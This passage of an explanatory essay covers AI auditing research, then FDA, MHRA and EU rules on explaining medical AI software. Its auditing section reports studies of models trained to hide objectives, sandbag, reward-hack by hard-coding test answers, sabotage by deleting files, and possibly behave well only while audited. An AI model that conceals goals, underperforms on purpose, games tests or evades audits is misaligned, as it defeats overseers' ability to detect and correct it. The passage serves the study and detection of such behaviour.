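A doctor has minutes to decide about one patient and cannot experiment on the software. An auditor, who examines a model for its developer, a buyer or a public authority, may have days or weeks. The auditor also asks about the whole model, for example whether the emergency department's X-ray software ever relies on the marker for a portable machine. If a sparse autoencoder suggests that the model responds to the marker, the auditor can test this by erasing the marker from a thousand X-rays and counting how many diagnoses change. Explanations can therefore be useful to an auditor even if some are wrong, as long as they suggest things worth testing and don't produce too many false leads.

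Most of the research on this question concerns general-purpose language models, and in much of it the auditor is itself an AI system.

### Planting a fault to see who finds it

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's faults, so auditors can't tell what share of them they have found. Researchers get around this with an auditing game. One team trains a model to have a particular fault, and other people try to find it without being told what it is. If only some of them have a certain tool, the difference in their success measures how much the tool helps.

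Marks, Treutlein and colleagues set such a game for human teams in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model's objective was to please the system that scored its answers during training, and they had trained it to conceal this. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the four teams found the objective. The techniques in the game included sparse autoencoders, but four teams are too few to show which technique led to success, especially as auditors vary in skill. The same people can't play again because they now know the answer.

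Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, therefore gave the game to an AI agent, which they could start afresh as often as they liked. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In one run, the model's internal features led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and it confirmed this by questioning the model. The researchers' paper, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, reports that single agents found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts and often failed because they fixated on an early idea. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

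Anthropic reports that interpretability tools and searching the training data were key to winning the game. However, the researchers had also used this game to develop the agent, so the agent may succeed less often on other models. Outside auditors may also lack access to the training data.

### Which tools helped an automated auditor

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test, with 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as agreeing with users who are wrong or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training the model on conversations that showed it or on documents that described it. They then trained the models not to admit the behaviour, using a milder and a stricter method. In a summary of the work, they report that models trained on documents admitted their behaviour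 in response to about 51% of test prompts before this step and about 2% after the stricter method.

The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most conditions it had one other tool. It then submitted ten guesses, and the researchers counted the audit as a success if any of them was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Needs access to the model's internals? | Audits that found the behaviour |
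|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a second AI model | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a second AI model | No | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer that the auditor has begun, with prompts from a second AI model | No | 51.6% |
| Pushing internal activity towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools all tested the model from the outside. They depended on the second AI model to write a large and varied set of prompts. When the auditor had to write its own prompts, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

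Five tools used the model's internals, and they helped mainly on the models that were easiest to audit. For models trained on documents, with the milder training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. That average includes the honesty tool, which scored 11 points below ordinary chat because it made models admit to faults they didn't have, so the other four must have averaged about 51%. On models with the stricter training, the five tools averaged three to four points worse than ordinary chat.

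The success of the outside tools should also be discounted somewhat. Having the model continue raw text worked in 86.6% of audits of the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from 40,000 documents describing it. A model trained that way will naturally produce similar documents when asked to continue a text, but a real fault is unlikely to be described in so many training documents. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stricter training, no tool of either kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. The audits also allowed ten guesses, which was generous because a real auditor would have to spend time ruling out the nine wrong ones.

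Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, but they clearly helped in some cases. For one version of a model that was sceptical about laws to regulate AI, the auditor found the scepticism in one of 16 attempts with chat alone. It succeeded in eight of 16 when it could also see the active features, several of which concerned regulation and government. But with either of two of the outside tools, it succeeded in 15 of 16.

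In another case, the auditor missed the fault even though the autoencoder's features pointed to it. The model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the expected test answers. The autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for cases where a tool produces relevant evidence but doesn't improve the audit. They expect that more capable auditing agents may narrow this gap.

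### How the fault got there

A planted fault may be easier to find by looking inside a model than one that arises by accident. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this by planting the same harmless habits in different ways. The habits were false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a tendency to mention submarines in military discussions. They adjusted the training so that the versions with a given habit showed it about equally often. Any difference in how easily a tool found the habit would then come mostly from how they had planted it.

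One of the tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. With its help, an AI investigator identified the habit 41.1% of the time on average in models that the researchers had trained directly, and 16.3% of the time in models that had learned the habit by imitating another model's answers. Szablewski and colleagues also trained some habits into models during a stage of ordinary training, which is closer to how a real fault might develop. The habits of those models were usually among the hardest to identify.

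The tools also worked best when they could compare the model with an earlier version that lacked the habit. A developer that updates its X-ray software could make that comparison, but a fault present from the start would be in both versions. The models in this study had only about a billion parameters, so the exact percentages may not hold for larger ones. The broader result still weakens any claim that a tool works because it found one planted fault.

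Auditing is harder still when a model deliberately conceals its abilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which human auditors had to identify which of five models were hiding their abilities. The auditors classified one model correctly at first and two after they could retrain the models. Measures of internal activity gave some correct warnings but also false alarms.

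### Predicting what a change will do

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected odd behaviour that language models showed in response to ordinary prompts, and planted no faults. They scored an explanation by whether it helped someone predict what the model would do if the prompt changed.

In one example, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain a piece of code containing a function that picks a random number. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", although the code did not use them as a maximum and a minimum. Gemma misstated the range of possible results in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30. This drop would be expected if the misleading names caused the mistake, but not if poor arithmetic did.

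The researchers produced 1,294 such test items for Gemma. For each one, an AI predictor read the original conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would substantially change how often the behaviour occurred. Some predictors could also use one of three internal tools, up to five times per item. The table gives the AUC of their estimates (guessing scores 0.5).

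| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With written descriptions of internal activity | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder features | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two made Gemini clearly worse. The tools still changed between 8% and 16% of Claude's answers. With the written descriptions, Claude's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that changed the behaviour and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that did not. Karvonen and colleagues say that these effects roughly cancel, though by their figures overall accuracy fell by about two points. The descriptions mostly made Claude more likely to answer "no effect", much as some explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI without helping them tell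 right advice from wrong.

One reason is that the descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but stated the causal link between them for only three of the 479 edits that changed the behaviour. The predictor had to guess the link from two topics appearing near each other, which it could already do by reading the conversation.

The same kinds of tools had helped in some auditing games, and Karvonen and colleagues plausibly explain the difference. A planted fault often shows up inside the model as a concept that doesn't belong, so an auditor only has to look for it. For example, if researchers train a model to keep a secret word, that word may be active inside the model when nobody has mentioned it. Natural behaviour more often depends on something in the prompt that anyone can see, and the hard part is knowing that it matters.

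There is little reason yet to assume that tools that succeed on planted faults will also succeed on natural ones. But the two tests also involved different tasks. In the prediction test, the predictor started with both the behaviour and a possible cause, whereas an auditor may know of neither. A tool could therefore still be good at suggesting causes to an auditor even if it is poor at judging between them.

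Karvonen and colleagues also doubt this. They took four published cases in which a tool that looks inside models had revealed why a model behaved strangely, and asked two older Claude models to guess the cause from a description of the behaviour. The published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time in every case. The test covered only four cases, and the people who wrote the descriptions left out the causes but knew them, which could have shaped the wording.

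The prediction test also did not allow the predictor to change anything inside the model, because that would have come close to running the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict. Auditors can make such changes. The result is therefore evidence against reading a model's internal activity for explanations, but much weaker evidence against switching features off to see what happens.

### What an explanation is worth

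Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose a more general measure, which works for auditors and doctors alike. An explanation is worth the best expected payoff that a decision-maker could get with it, minus the best they could get without it:

value = *E*[ max*ₐ* *E*(*u* | *z*) ] − max*ₐ* *E*(*u*)

Here *a* is the action, *u* is the payoff and *z* is the explanation. In the first term, an ideal decision-maker sees the explanation, works out what it implies and picks the best action. The outer *E* averages over all possible explanations. In the second term, the decision-maker must pick the same action for every case.

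Suppose an auditor must say whether a developer trained a model on toxic comments. Half of all models had such training, so without an explanation the auditor is right 50% of the time. An explanation from a sparse autoencoder then lists the model's most important features for one comment. In this invented example, a feature for insults makes the list for 70% of the models with toxic training and 20% of the others. The best strategy is to answer "toxic" when the feature appears and "not toxic" when it doesn't, which is right for 70% of the first group and 80% of the second. The explanation therefore raises the auditor's accuracy by 25 percentage points, to 75%.

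If only 5% of models had toxic training, the same list would not improve the auditor's decisions. The auditor would be right 95% of the time by always answering "not toxic". When the insult feature appeared, the chance of toxic training would rise to only about 16%, so "not toxic" would still be the best answer. The feature would be of some use if missing a toxic model were much worse than raising a false alarm.

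Guo and colleagues ran a real version of this audit with two models, one trained on data that included toxic comments and one on data without them. A language model, Qwen3-14B, stood in for the human auditor and saw between one and five of the most important features. The experiment therefore provides no direct evidence about people.

Three features held nearly all the information that an ideal auditor could use, but Qwen used little of it. One or two features didn't improve its accuracy, three improved it by two percentage points, and five by four points. The fourth and fifth features added almost no information, so they apparently made the evidence easier to use. Guo and colleagues suggest training readers to use more of the available information, which would make more sense here than improving the autoencoder.

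People can also benefit from an explanation that contains no information. In an earlier experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive with the help of an AI. Heat maps over the words raised their accuracy by ten points, while heat maps that highlighted words at random raised it by seven (95% confidence interval 3 to 10). Random highlighting contains no information about the review, so it must have helped in some other way, perhaps by making people read more carefully or follow the AI more often. Researchers who compared the real heat maps only with no heat maps would have credited the whole ten points to the maps' content.

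The framework also implies that an ideal doctor who already has the X-ray and the model's prediction learns nothing from a heat map, because software computes the heat map from those two. A heat map can help only because real doctors don't extract all the information from an X-ray.

This argument doesn't carry over fully to auditors, because they are uncertain about the model itself. Two models can give the same answer to the same input for different reasons, and their internal activity may reveal the difference. So an auditor can in principle gain something from looking inside a model that an ideal doctor cannot. Whether this is worth the effort depends on how much the auditor could learn by giving the model more inputs instead, which was usually the better use of time in the AuditBench experiments.

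### Causal claims with missing assumptions

An auditor might switch off a feature labelled "portable machine" in the X-ray software, see the pneumonia score fall, and conclude that the software diagnoses pneumonia because of the machine marker. This causal conclusion follows only if the feature carries no other information, such as information about the lung shadow, and if switching it off did not disturb the rest of the network in some unrelated way.

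Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers often leave such assumptions unstated. They describe work by Makelov and colleagues in which changing what looked like the right pattern of internal activity had the expected effect on a model's behaviour. But an unrelated pattern in the same part of the activity had the same effect, so the first result, though real, didn't show that the model normally used the pattern.

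Lin and Liu examined ten papers on mechanistic interpretability and found none with a section stating its causal assumptions. In eight, the researchers relied fully or partly on a good test score to support a causal claim, without separately stating the assumptions the claim needed. The sample was small and hand-picked, and a dedicated section is a demanding standard, since six of the ten papers discussed some assumptions elsewhere. None of a further 30 papers appeared to have such a section, but this is even weaker evidence because the two people who classified them saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, where the section would not normally show up.

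The proposed remedy takes little extra work. Researchers would say whether a claim is causal, explain what justifies it, list its assumptions, test at least one of them, and say how the conclusion would change if the assumptions were wrong. For the X-ray software, the auditor could check the result of switching off the feature by also erasing the marker from the images. If both changes lowered the score in the same patients, the claim would be much stronger.

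*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study later found that both were partly right, but that they couldn't be compared because their methods differed. A hospital that commissioned two audits of one product could also get contradictory explanations, with no third team to resolve them.

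Lan and colleagues argue that users in fields such as medicine can't yet certify these findings. They call for a public platform where researchers keep reviewing published work, post failed replications and gradually agree on guidelines. Their early suggestions include running every method on a randomised network, as Adebayo and colleagues did with heat maps, and reporting the cases where the method fails.

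### Internal evidence and the decision to release

AI developers already use interpretability tools in audits before releasing a model, and report the results in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested it. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Anthropic's cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5 report using the tools on questions that behaviour alone can't settle, such as whether a model recognised a test without saying so. Nobody can check those answers independently, and the cards mostly present them with caution.

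Karvonen and colleagues don't describe a release decision that evidence from inside the model changed. To show such a change, a developer would have to say what it would have decided from the behavioural tests alone. A card that lists only the two kinds of evidence and the decision to release doesn't show whether the internal evidence affected that decision.

Behavioural evidence can be enough for an auditor to oppose a release, at least in an exercise. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of Anthropic's own audit on five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting files or breaking code. An automated agent put the models through about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher who normally does this job before releases had two hours to review the results.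 The researcher classified all five correctly, was more than 97% sure about the saboteurs, and said they would "try hard to block broad deployment."

The researcher used the models' actions and writing as evidence, including reasoning in which one model referred to its hidden goal of sabotage. The automated agent's summary identified only one of the three saboteurs, because averages over so many conversations hid the incriminating ones. The researcher found the other two by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

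These saboteurs were easier to catch because nobody had trained them to hide what they were doing. Treutlein and colleagues say future tests should include models that recognise an audit and behave well until it is over. Reading more conversations would help little against such a model, so internal evidence would be most likely to change a release decision in that case.

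## Do medical regulators base their decisions on explanations?

The developer of a general-purpose model mostly decides for itself when to release it, but a company that sells diagnostic software usually has to satisfy a medical regulator first. The regulator could use explanations to look for faults, as an auditor does, or could make the company provide them for doctors. Neither would necessarily affect whether the regulator allows the product onto the market. Even if the law requires explanations and regulators say they need them, that decision may still depend on how well the software performed in tests.

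In the United States, an explanation can settle a more basic matter, which is whether the FDA reviews the software at all.

### An exemption that depends on explanation

In 2016, Congress decided that some software that advises health professionals is not a medical device and so falls outside the FDA's device rules. The exemption depends on the software's intended purpose, which has to meet four criteria:

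1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as an electrocardiogram trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports health professionals, or gives them recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables professionals to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations when they decide about a patient.

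To be exempt, software must meet all four criteria, the fourth of which requires a kind of explanation. The pneumonia software in the emergency department fails the first criterion because it analyses X-rays, so no heat map could exempt it. The melanoma classifiers and brain-scan software in the experiments on clinicians also fail the first criterion because they analyse images. Much of the research on medical explanations therefore concerns products that could never use this exemption.

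The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current, non-binding interpretation of the criteria. The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by telling professionals what the software is for, which patients it suits and what information it needs. Developers should also describe its general method in plain language, the data used to develop it and the results of validation studies, including any patient groups in which its performance is untested or varies widely. The output should include relevant facts about the individual patient and identify missing or unexpected data.

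Much of this is not an explanation in the usual sense, because validation results show how well the software works but not why it gave this answer for this patient. The FDA adds that it helps to show how the software applied its logic to the patient, for example which of the patient's details matched which criteria in a guideline. Developers of complex or proprietary software have to provide the same background as everyone else, and they should put the most relevant information first to avoid overloading the reader. These recommendations don't require anyone to trace the model's internal computation.

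### Two lists of drugs

Two of the FDA's examples show how much can depend on the information supplied with a program. One program ranks approved chemotherapy drugs for a patient with cancer, and the other ranks approved treatments for a patient with depression. Both compare details from the patient's record with outcomes in a database of clinical studies. Neither is for urgent decisions, and the FDA assumes that both meet the first three criteria.

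| What the doctor can see | Cancer program | Depression program |
|---|---|---|
| Patient information that the program considers | Yes | Yes |
| Full reports of the clinical studies | Yes | No |
| Which studies best match the patient | Yes | No |
| Warnings from the drugs' official labels | Yes | No |
| Status | Exempt | Medical device |

The developer of the depression program could apparently take it out of device regulation by adding the missing items, which wouldn't change any of its recommendations. If the program ranked the wrong treatment first for one patient in ten, it would still do so afterwards. Doctors would be more likely to notice, but each doctor who used the program would have to judge the evidence instead of the FDA.

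The fourth criterion concerns what the software is intended to enable, not how well doctors do that job. The FDA notes that some developers may need usability tests, but doesn't ask them to show that doctors reject wrong recommendations. Doctors can still rely on software that fully discloses its sources. The physicians who tested CORA, for example, read the cited passages and still often gave up right answers.

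A third example, closer to machine learning, is a program that uses a woman's medical record, including her latest mammogram report, to list options for follow-up. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and describes its purpose, users and outputs. The FDA would still regulate it as a device, because doctors can't see which information it takes from the record, whether its development and validation data were independent, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

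Feature attribution could fill the last of those gaps, but the others require better documentation. The FDA doesn't recommend testing whether the listed variables drove the output. This matters little for a program that follows published guidelines step by step, since its developer can state its rules exactly. But a list that misstated which variables drove a neural network's output would look just as complete to the doctor as an accurate one.

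### What the FDA relaxed in 2026

The 2026 guidance replaced a 2022 version, under which software generally had to offer a list of options to qualify. The FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For instance, software could recommend one antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

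Two law firms describe this change differently. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* treats such software as eligible for the statutory exemption. Covington points out that the FDA has kept its interpretation of the statute and has only chosen not to enforce it in these cases. The guidance supports Covington's reading, so the FDA could reverse the policy without a change in the law. Covington also notes that the FDA hasn't defined when a single recommendation is "clinically appropriate".

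The change may improve decisions, because the 2022 policy pushed developers towards lists, and radiologists in an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues followed wrong diagnoses most often when GPT-4 gave them a ranked list of five. But the experiment involved scans, so it is only indirect evidence about software that could qualify for the exemption.

According to Cooley, the FDA also no longer treats risk scores as strictly ineligible for exemption from regulation. One example in the guidance is a program that predicts a patient's risk of future heart attacks and similar events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA would not regulate that program, but it would regulate one that used the same information to predict an event within the next 24 hours.

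The difference is urgency, because the FDA considers that software for time-critical decisions can't meet the fourth criterion. It reasons that a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. It also expects automation bias to be worse in urgent situations, where people may follow a wrong suggestion or fail to act because the software did not prompt them. The 2022 guidance had placed this restriction under the third criterion, and Covington sees little practical difference from the change. The FDA still hasn't said how urgent a decision must be to count as "time-critical".

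Cooley objects that physicians make urgent decisions throughout their work, and that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single article, published in 2004 by the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics. That support is thin, but later experiments on clinicians show that the concern is well founded. In the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, for example, a biased model lowered hospital clinicians' accuracy with or without heat maps. Those clinicians were reading vignettes, not treating patients in an emergency, so the weaker part of the FDA's position is its assumption that a professional with enough time and information will not rely primarily on the software.

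The FDA's guidance lists AI among the general methods that a developer might describe, but it gives no specific advice on products such as chatbots for clinicians. Covington's description of the guidance as silent on AI is therefore slightly too strong. One of the guidance's examples is a program that suggests diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory results, which a language model could also do. The developer might offer the model's chain of thought as the basis for each diagnosis, and the doctor could then be reviewing a convincing explanation that differs from the model's real basis.

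### What authorisation depends on

Software that fails any of the four criteria is a device, and its manufacturer normally needs the FDA's permission to sell it, though the FDA exempts some low-risk types. Manufacturers of most AI devices get this permission by showing that the product is as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale. The evidence required depends on the type of device. For software that marks possible abnormalities on X-rays and mammograms, US regulations require the manufacturer to describe the algorithm's inputs, outputs, main components and limits. The manufacturer must also show in tests that the software improves the performance of the people who read the images.

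The first requirement is for an explanation of the software's design, which helps a reviewer judge whether the tests were suitable. To meet the second, the manufacturer has to show that readers find more disease, or raise fewer false alarms, when they use the software. It can't do this by explaining individual outputs.

British rules place even less weight on explanations. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, works with manufacturers in a programme called the AI Airlock to find out where current rules fit AI products badly. In its *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025), the agency says that the UK's device regulations do not address explainability, and that many devices now in use, including some in high-risk settings, are not fully explainable. A British standard on risk management does call for explanations,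 but it allows a manufacturer to justify an opaque model and reduce its risks in other ways.

The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) describes what assessors examine in diagnostic tests, such as software that reads tissue samples. They check how reliably the test measures what it should (analytical performance), how well its results identify patients with the condition (clinical performance), and whether good evidence links the measurement to the condition (scientific validity). Scientific validity comes closest to an explanation, but it concerns the biology of the disease. A well-established link between a tumour's appearance and a genetic change would count as evidence, even if nobody knew how the software recognised that appearance.

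A manufacturer can often get a device authorised without explaining individual outputs, but an explanation might still influence an assessor. Heat maps that highlight the wrong organ could lead an assessor to question a device with good test results, while sensible ones could make an assessor less likely to scrutinise a weak validation study. Researchers could test this by giving experienced assessors the same application with and without explanations. Half of the files would contain a planted fault that the explanations reveal. The researchers would compare how often the assessors found the fault, asked for more evidence or refused the product.

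### What British regulators say they need

In March 2025, the MHRA brought together people from the health service, government, universities and industry to discuss explainability. It published their views that October in *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, which it says is not formal policy.

Participants agreed that different people need different explanations. Clinicians mainly need a local explanation, which covers one output, such as why the software diagnosed pneumonia in a particular patient. Regulators mainly need a global explanation of how the model behaves across all its cases. According to the workshop report, regulators who lack insight into how an algorithm works are less able to predict its failures and protect patients. Auditors want similar insight from a model's internal features, and a global explanation that revealed reliance on the portable-machine marker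 would certainly be useful to a regulator. But the workshop collected opinions about what would help and did not test whether regulators predicted failures better when given such explanations.

Participants also had doubts about current explanation methods. They discussed SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to an output, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the software's behaviour around one case. Both produce an explanation through a further calculation, which itself needs explaining. The MHRA warns that explanation methods often add another layer to interpret without showing how the software reaches its output, and that the added complexity can increase the risk of human error.

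Participants suggested two ways to check explanations. The first was to compare several explanation methods and see where they agree. This could expose an unreliable method, although methods that share an assumption can all make the same mistake. The second was to compare the explanations with what clinicians find plausible from experience. This is riskier because it could favor persuasive explanations over faithful ones.

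The pilot tried several kinds of explanation on OncoFlow, a program for the meetings where cancer specialists plan treatment. OncoFlow summarises patients' reports, then suggests treatments from published guidelines. The simplest version used fixed rules to extract information and would have been the easiest to explain, but it performed poorly. Language models extracted the information with up to 90% accuracy. The developers used SHAP and LIME to show which clinical details influenced the outputs, and had the program quote the relevant parts of the guidelines.

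The team also surveyed 16 clinicians. Twelve rated understanding the AI's reasoning as extremely important, and only one was comfortable accepting recommendations without any explanation. Seven wanted a full account of the data and logic, six preferred step-by-step reasoning, and three were satisfied with a brief summary. The MHRA concludes that explanations "enhanced user trust and understanding", but the OncoFlow study did not compare treatment decisions made with and without them. These clinicians wanted explanations, but clinicians in earlier experiments gave high ratings to explanations that did not improve their decisions.

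Some of the MHRA's recommendations from the pilot don't depend on tracing a model's reasoning. The agency suggests that guidance encourage confidence indicators, better training, and displays that show what information the software used and what it left out. For example, when a report did not give a tumour's grade, OncoFlow output "Not Reported" instead of a guess. A doctor can look up the missing grade without knowing how the model works.

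### From explanations to monitoring

Another project in the pilot tested FAMOS, a dashboard that tracks the quality of the images a hospital feeds into its AI software, changes in the software's outputs, and how often staff agree with the software. Its developers tried it in Glasgow and Leeds, where four people at each site read chest X-rays with AI advice. Agreement with the AI rose over time in Glasgow and stayed fairly stable in Leeds.

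The MHRA's summary calls the Glasgow result a pattern of over-reliance, but the chapter with the results says only that it may suggest automation bias. The more cautious wording is better because readers who learn that the software is usually right ought to agree with it more often, and the interim results don't separate agreement with right advice from agreement with wrong advice. The Glasgow readers were also all trainees, and some of their sessions were at night or early in the morning. In Leeds, three of the four readers were radiographers with more than ten years' experience, and everyone worked normal hours. There were only eight readers across both sites, so one unusually trusting person could account for much of the difference between them.

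Even so, the dashboard gives regulators information that they need and can't get from an explanation. When a manufacturer relies on doctors to catch its software's errors, patients' protection depends on how carefully the doctors check, which may change after authorisation. The MHRA's Phase 2 report gives the example of TORTUS, a program that turns conversations with patients into clinical notes. It had a precision of 0.989 in real use, so roughly one in 90 of the items it produced was wrong. Workshop participants expected doctors to check the notes less carefully as they got used to finding no errors.

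The MHRA therefore recommends that manufacturers monitor human oversight throughout a product's life. Possible warning signs include doctors spending less time reviewing outputs or making fewer edits. Neither is conclusive, since an experienced user may work faster without missing more errors, but a hospital can record both automatically.

Only one of the 31 Phase 2 recommendations mentions explainability. Under it, manufacturers of AI diagnostic tests would design explanations in close collaboration with clinicians. Three others directly concern human oversight. The MHRA would provide guidance on how to show that oversight is meaningful, manufacturers would check whether it remains meaningful in practice, and the independent bodies that assess devices would judge whether it suits the product and its clinical setting.

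Elsewhere in the report, the MHRA does say that explanations should support safe use, assessment and auditing, and it gives one promising example. PANProfiler examines microscope slides of bowel tumours, and its developer supplements each diagnostic result with measurements of the tissue and tumour in the slide. The MHRA considers this easier to verify than a heat map. A pathologist could check the measurements against the slide, but could not check whether the model used them.

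The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published its recommendations for a new British framework in September 2026, and the government has yet to respond. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the commission's central conclusion was that regulation should be proportionate and cover a product's whole life, because AI products can change quickly and perform differently from place to place. The Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation* lists the main recommendations as faster access to safe and effective AI, continuous monitoring in real use, public access to safety information, and tougher powers to protect patients. None of these recommendations requires the software to explain individual outputs.

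### The European AI Act

European law has more explicit requirements. Three articles of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, concern explanations or the human oversight they are supposed to support.

Article 13 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that organisations using them, such as hospitals, can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy and limits and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. The article doesn't require every system to produce a heat map or a written reason with each result.

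Article 14 requires providers to make human oversight possible. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output. The experiments on clinicians suggest that even if a provider builds all the necessary controls, doctors could still rarely override the system when it is wrong.

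Article 86 gives some people affected by a decision the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role in it and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most systems listed in Annex III, which includes software for credit scoring and for the triage of emergency patients. Medical devices fall under a different list, Annex I. Article 86 might therefore entitle a patient to an explanation if AI software put them low in the emergency queue, but it would not entitle them to one for an AI diagnosis from an X-ray. Any explanation would come from the hospital after the decision, so it would not affect whether the product reached the market.

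The EU has also postponed much of this. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, cites delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up the national bodies that would oversee and assess AI systems. The amended *Article 113* gives new dates for the part of the Act that contains Articles 13 and 14.

| Provision | Diagnostic X-ray software | Emergency triage software in Annex III |
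|---|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 14 | 2 August 2028 | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 86 | Does not cover it | Apparently 2 August 2026 |

Article 86, which gives the right to an explanation, is outside the postponed part of the Act. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that the amendments changed only the start dates they specifically addressed, so the right seems to have kept the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk were postponed to December 2027, so probably no one can use the right before then.

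No European assessor has to apply Articles 13 and 14 to medical devices yet, so the articles can't have determined any authorisation. Their effect will also be gradual. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a company that lawfully put a model of a product on the market before the deadline can keep selling it without meeting the new duties, as long as the design doesn't materially change. A hospital could therefore buy X-ray software in 2029 that has never had to comply with either article.

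The articles might also apply to medical devices in a different form. The 2026 amendments allow the European Commission to limit particular AI Act requirements where device law already gives equivalent protection. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Provisional Deal Announced* describes a separate proposal from December 2025 that would add AI requirements to device law and make device law the main set of rules for these products.

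### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Regulators' reliance on performance has a philosophical defence. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London argued that it is a mistake to demand explanations from AI at the expense of accuracy, because medicine doesn't hold its other tools to that standard. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone understood how it relieved pain, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although its mechanism remains uncertain. Evidence that the drugs worked gave them good reason to do so.

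London also doubts that explanations are a safe guide, because much of what doctors believe about the causes of disease is incomplete or wrong. Treatments with a convincing rationale have often failed in trials. In the late 1980s, for example, a large trial found that drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack increased deaths, although doctors had good physiological reasons to expect the opposite. A regulator who approved software because its explanations sounded right could make the same kind of error. London thinks regulators should instead establish that a system is accurate for a specific task and restrict it to that task.

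Octopath, a Phase 2 product that examines tissue samples for cancer, shows the danger of judging AI by what experts already recognise. In the workshop, its developers said it detected 32% more dividing cells than pathologists did. According to the MHRA, molecular staining indicated that a high proportion of its detections matched biological signs of cell division. A pathologist who looked only at the image might have dismissed many of them as mistakes. The staining was a better test of the detections than an explanation of the software's reasons could have been.

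The main reply to London is that software and drugs fail in different ways. An image model's accuracy may depend on the make of a hospital's scanner, whereas a lithium tablet contains the same substance in every hospital, even though patients respond to it differently. A trial can show that a model was accurate with the equipment, patients and staff in the trial, but its accuracy elsewhere depends on which cues it learned to use. A model that recognises pneumonia from the lungs should work better on new X-ray machines than one that relies on the portable-machine marker, even if both did equally well in the trial.

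The Airlock projects support the premise of this reply. Octopath's sensitivity was about 91% overall but varied notably from week to week, which its developers attributed to changes in the patients. In the FAMOS project, X-rays from Glasgow had twice as many artefacts, such as jewellery, as those from Leeds. TORTUS's safeguard against attempts to manipulate the program greatly reduced out-of-scope output in virtual tests, but it made no significant difference in real use because real users were not trying to manipulate the program.

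It doesn't follow that regulators should require explanations, because they could instead require each hospital to test and monitor the software. This is consistent with London's emphasis on evidence for a particular use, but it takes time. Suppose the X-ray software catches 90% of pneumonias until the hospital buys new machines, and then catches 80%. For an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual level of significance, the hospital would need this many confirmed cases of pneumonia:

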